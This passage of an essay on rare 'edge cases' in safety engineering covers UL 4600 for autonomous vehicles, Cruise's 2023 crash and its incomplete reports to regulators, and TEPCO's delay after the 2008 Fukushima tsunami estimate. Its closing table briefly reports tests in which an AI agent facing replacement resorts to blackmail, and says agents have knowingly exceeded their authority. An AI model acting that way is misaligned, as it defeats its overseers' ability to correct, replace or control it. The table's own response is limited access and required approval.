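UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), usually called UL 4600, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim that the vehicle is safe. The standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or tests. Most of its 281 pages list things that might go wrong, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, calls these "Did you think of that?" items in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

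Engineers don't have to design for every item. The standard sorts items into four levels. Engineers must address the mandatory items. They may leave out a required item only if it cannot apply to their vehicle, and a highly recommended one only if they record a good reason. The recommended items are optional. Engineers can still decide that a case is too rare to matter, but for most items they have to write down why, so that an assessor can check the argument.

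A useful record of a dismissal would also say what should reopen it. For example:

- **Case:** the car must choose between hitting a younger and an older pedestrian.
- **Decision:** no special rule; the car brakes.
- **Reason:** the sensors cannot estimate age reliably, and a false alarm could cause a needless swerve.
- **Reopen if:** new software estimates age, or a review of serious crashes finds such a choice.

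UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case after release. According to Fratrik and Nneji (2020), they check whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. Cruise could have counted how often its cars moved after a collision before anyone had located every pedestrian nearby. Even one such event would have contradicted the assumption that pulling over was safe.

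Decision-makers can reopen a case only if the field data reaches them. Cruise's remote operators saw and heard the accident within seconds, but the company first labelled it a minor collision. More than six hours later, an engineer who had looked at the data himself sent the first message telling staff generally that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise's first two written reports to federal regulators did not mention that the car had dragged her.

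Following UL 4600 does not guarantee that a company's reasons are good. The independent assessor may be one of the company's employees, and the company need not publish the result. According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard's lists are not exhaustive and its requirements may not be sufficient. A written reason is still much easier to challenge than a remark in a meeting.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

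The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows what can happen when a company receives new evidence but does not change its plans. In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast, including the part near Fukushima, which had no record of such an earthquake. The panel estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch.

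In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that water from such an earthquake could reach about 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant. The plant's defences were designed for a maximum of 5.7 metres, and four of its six reactors stood on ground 10 metres high.

TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumption. That July they decided to ask a committee of civil engineers to study the method, and put off building defences in the meantime. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site several metres deep and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

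Asking for a second opinion was reasonable. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.2% a year, so there was roughly a 0.6% risk that the wave would come during a three-year study. But the harm would be enormous, and TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions during the study, such as fitting watertight doors and putting spare generators on higher ground. TEPCO also set no firm date to start building defences if the doubts remained.

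TEPCO might not have saved the plant by acting on the 2008 estimate. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation, and the water came over the site from a different direction. Japan's Supreme Court found in 2022 that a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. Watertight rooms and generators placed higher up would have depended less on predicting the wave correctly, which is the advantage of a general fallback over a defence against one scenario.

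### When attention costs too much

Precautions such as braking can also cause harm. In 2024 Cruise recalled software on up to 1,194 vehicles because it could make them brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind, according to the notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Braking then can cause a collision. Fear of false alarms can be dangerous too, since it led Uber to add the one-second delay in braking before the fatal crash in Tempe.

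Every special rule also makes the software harder to test. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that could conflict, and 200 rules form 19,900. Cruise's car had one response for frontal impacts and another for some side impacts, and it harmed the woman by choosing the wrong one. A simple rule to stay still after hitting anyone would have been less convenient for traffic but less prone to error.

Work on edge cases does the most harm when it delays a system that would save lives. Suppose a company with Waymo's safety record puts off 100 million miles of driving for a year while it works on trolley cases, and people make the same trips in ordinary cars. At the rates reported earlier, human drivers would have about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death, and the company's cars would have about one. The delay would cause about 20 serious crashes. At Freewheeling's illustrative rate of one trolley case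 per 12 billion miles, the company's cars would have met 0.008 trolley cases over that distance. Even if the work helped for ten years of similar driving, it would improve the outcome of less than a tenth of one case.

This is the best argument for leaving trolley cases alone, but it depends on a measured safety advantage in the same conditions. Cruise's chief executive also cited his cars' overall record, which was much shorter. A company can often avoid the choice by withdrawing its cars only from the situation in question and continuing to run them where they are safe.

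Ignoring a case can also cause delay. After the 2023 accident and Cruise's poor handling of the regulators, the company lost its California permit, halted its driverless service and cut 24% of its workforce.

### Four cases from start to finish

Cases that people dismiss in the same words can call for different responses. For each of four such cases, the table starts with the purpose of the case and ends with a decision.

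| Step | Choice of victims by age | Stopped school bus | Rare harmful chatbot reply | AI agent facing replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the case for? | Usually testing a principle | Predicting a failure on the road | Predicting a failure in use | Refuting the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone; predicting misconduct in similar situations |
| Would an answer change the design? | Seldom: braking is usually best, and sensors cannot judge age reliably | Yes: the car must stop and wait | Yes: it affects training, filters and monitoring | Yes: it affects training, access and supervision |
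| How often does it occur? | Nobody has counted; Waymo's record suggests fewer than 3 per 100 million miles | Often, wherever school buses run | At one in a million replies, 1,000 times a day for a billion queries | No known blackmail over replacement in real use, but agents have knowingly exceeded their authority |
| How bad is it? | Usually one death, whichever person the car hits | It could kill a child | From bad advice to help with a weapon | Depends on what the agent can reach |
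| Will future use differ? | Yes, if sensors learn to estimate age | Yes, with new cities and software versions | Yes: some users search for ways around safeguards | Yes: companies are giving agents more access and less supervision |
| What should the company do? | Add no special rule, record why, and review serious crashes | Fix it, avoid bus routes at school times until the fix works, and count violations per mile | Train general principles, monitor real use, and accept a published rate only for minor harms | Train general principles, keep some tests out of training, limit access, and require approval for serious actions |
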